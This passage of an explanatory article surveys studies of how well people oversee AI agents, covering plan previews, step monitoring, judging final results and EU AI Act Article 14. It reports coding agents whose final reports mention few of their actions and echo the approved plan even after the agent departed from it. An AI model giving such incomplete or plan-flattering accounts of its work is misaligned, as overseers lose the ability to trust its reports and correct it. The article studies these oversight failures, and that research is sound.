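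| Set an alarm | Correct | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | Correct | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81 | 6 |

Across the two groups that could not edit the plans, an average of 87 per cent of participants trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the correct ones. A participant's approval therefore gave no indication of whether a plan was sound. He et al. think the plans looked trustworthy because they were clearly and logically structured. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most participants did not apply it.

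These results understate how well people predicted outcomes. He and colleagues counted it as a mistake to trust any plan that experts had marked down, yet the flawed plan for the credit card task produced the right result 78 per cent of the time, so it was reasonable to expect it to work. The Japan trip task had the opposite problem. Its plan was correct, so everyone who trusted it counted as well calibrated, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request.

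Even a top-rated plan is limited evidence of what an agent will do. Of the 717 cases with such a plan, 235 ended in a wrong result. In about half of these, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce an action the software could carry out.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but lowered success where the plan was already right. Success at setting the alarm was 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that could not edit the plan, and 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could. Participants who could edit plans judged them no more accurately and found the work more demanding.

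The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared, so its success rates are out of date. The finding about people may be less dated. A better model writes fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be just as hard to see, and an overseer who has approved fifty good plans has less reason to look for them.

Mittal and colleagues recommend a stronger preview, an interactive dry run of the entire task. In the Japanese example, the agent would choose the itinerary and hotels and show them to the traveller without reserving anything. This would reveal the wrong itinerary, which the plan did not contain, while correcting it was still free. But a room shown in the dry run may be gone by the time the agent tries to book it, and some actions, such as asking another person a question, can't be rehearsed without actually doing them.

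### Watching it work

The overseer gets direct evidence of the agent's capability only once it starts, and by then some of its actions may be irreversible. In He and colleagues' study, half of the participants saw each action before it took effect and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. For the trip to Japan, this raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan. More than three quarters of these participants still got a wrong result after approving the steps themselves. Supervising the steps also did not make people significantly better at judging whether the final result was right.

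When an agent works for many minutes, its overseer may not know even what it is currently doing. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that eight participants had trouble following what an agent was doing, including whether it was still computing. One had received the output four minutes earlier and could not see why the agent was still working. An overseer in this position can't tell whether the agent is progressing slowly or not at all, which is the most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' collection.

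Few people want to watch an agent the whole time. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review. An agent that stops at milestones gives the overseer time to look, but subtle bugs are still hard to see.

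Automatic checks can replace some human monitoring. *ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that makes a coding agent follow the user's rules and shows which ones the agent has satisfied. Nine of the 12 participants initially doubted that agents would follow their rules, and they became more confident after using the tool. One participant, who used to check his code at every stage, now left much of this to the tool. His confidence is justified for the rules he wrote if the tool tests them properly, but he could easily come to trust the agent on requirements he never wrote down.

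### Judging the finished result

When the agent has finished, the traveller gets a message that everything is arranged. In He and colleagues' study, only 37 per cent of the people who left the trip to Japan entirely to the agent judged the result correctly. The agent was right in 6 per cent of cases, so at least 57 per cent of these participants must have trusted a wrong result.

An agent's final report contains little of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions by real developers. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries normally omit things, and the method exaggerated the omission because each claim could match only one action, so a sentence saying that the agent had updated twelve files would have counted as covering one of them.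 But the share was no higher in sessions that later needed human correction, which is more worrying for an overseer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how far the agents departed from their plans:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that also appear in the log in the same order / all planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but instead reads two files, makes the edit and never runs the test, the divergence is 1/3. As divergence rose, the final reports increasingly resembled the plan more than the actions. An overseer who had approved the plan would then read a report that seemed to confirm it. The measure of resemblance may account for part of this trend, though. When the log contains every planned step in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so only sessions that departed from the plan could have reports that matched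 the plan better.

The study does not establish how often the reports were false. The language model that checked the claims against the logs accepted 66 of a sample of 99, while a person accepted only 36, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

Checking an agent's work is better than relying on the agent's report, but it doesn't always reveal errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct output, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Better tools may not be enough to fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged whether an agent's finished work was correct,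 and an interface designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

Overseers also overestimate how often an agent succeeds when they miss some of its failures. If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and the overseer notices only half of the 20 failures, the overseer will think it succeeded 90 times. Using the agent every day does not correct this estimate, because the overseer keeps counting missed failures as successes.

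People may also miss a problem because they are judging something else. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message and then compare it with an agent's draft. Nearly half preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. Had they all sent the agent's version, harmful disclosures of private information would have risen from 15.7 to 55.0 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose drafts by older models that disclosed sensitive information, so the study measures how often reviewers let such disclosures through rather than how often agents make them. Reviewers typically let them through because they were thinking about tone and wording.

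Making review compulsory doesn't ensure that people will do it carefully. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires their approval at three points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two, about a third, chose one of the two highest ratings, 22 were neutral and 19 chose one of the two lowest. These are statements of trust, and the team did not observe anyone skipping a check or establish whether the summaries needed one.

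### When the overseer sees only the output

An overseer can judge every result correctly and still not be able to predict the next one. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had a coding agent build a 3D scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator looked only at the rendered picture and commented on what was wrong. A run succeeded if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and did not overlap another.

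The agent started with no ready-made functions and added those that passed review to a library for reuse. It did ten runs at each of three levels of instruction detail, and none of the 30 succeeded. Objects were usually present and the right size, but in every run the agent failed to avoid collisions.

The clearest failures followed a cycle. The agent's code checked every new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since a tree has to touch the ground, every position counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing anything. The evaluator reported that the trees and cars were missing. The agent then changed the code to place them without checking for collisions with the house, and objects overlapped. When the evaluator pointed this out, the agent restored the full check and the trees and cars disappeared again.

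Each comment was accurate, but the picture did not show that the ground was the cause. When Wang and Wang added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision check, the agent succeeded within three cycles in all three tests. They conclude that the agent could program well enough and that the feedback lacked the necessary information.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but small, with one evaluator, one task and one family of models. The successful runs also had up to three cycles, while the others stopped after two. The extra instruction supplied the solution to the exact bug, so the success of those runs doesn't show that an overseer who could read the code would have found it. Wang and Wang suggest something between the picture and the full code, such as a notice that the program had run out of time while placing objects. With that notice, the evaluator could at least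 have distinguished a tree the agent forgot from one it couldn't place.

The cause of the failed picture matters more for the next handover than the picture itself, because the overseer needs to know the cause to tell which tasks are safe to delegate. An agent that leaves out trees may do well on a scene without any, while an agent that treats the ground as an obstacle will fail on any scene where objects stand on it.

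### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to understand them. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The article could therefore cover an agent that filters job applications, but it would not normally cover one that books holidays.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, override it, and stop it. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 13 requires instructions that state, among other things, the system's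 accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Readers can check the current text of the Act to see whether the duty already binds them.

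Deciding not to use a system in a particular situation means judging it while it is idle, so this part of Article 14 depends on what overseers can know before handover. The difficulty of meeting the duty depends on what "understand" means. A manual and some training could be enough if overseers only have to know what the system is for and which general weaknesses its provider has found, although owners of cars with adaptive cruise control still got a third of the questions about its limitations wrong after six months. If overseers have to tell whether an agent will handle a given case properly today, none of the studies of agents described here shows people doing so reliably. In He and colleagues' study, participants could read the agent's whole plan and still trusted bad plans as readily as good ones.

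That evidence doesn't show that the duty is impossible to meet. The participants were mostly students, developers and people recruited online. A trained official who handles the same kind of application every day, with an agent whose tools and permissions rarely change, has an easier task than a traveller with a general-purpose agent. It is also easier to give overseers a working stop button, or to withhold the agent's permission to send and delete, than to teach them to predict what the agent will do.

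Asking overseers for predictions is a direct way to test whether they understand an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that before a reviewer's agent gets more authority, the reviewer should say what the agent's proposed action will affect, how to reverse that action, and where to find the evidence for the agent's claims, and only then see the answer. Differences between the predictions and what the agent does would show what the reviewer has misunderstood. This tests the overseer's knowledge before the action, whereas most of the studies above measured trust or the ability to spot errors afterwards. A provider or employer could use the same test to show that overseers understand a high-risk system, but would have to repeat it whenever an update changed the agent's behaviour.
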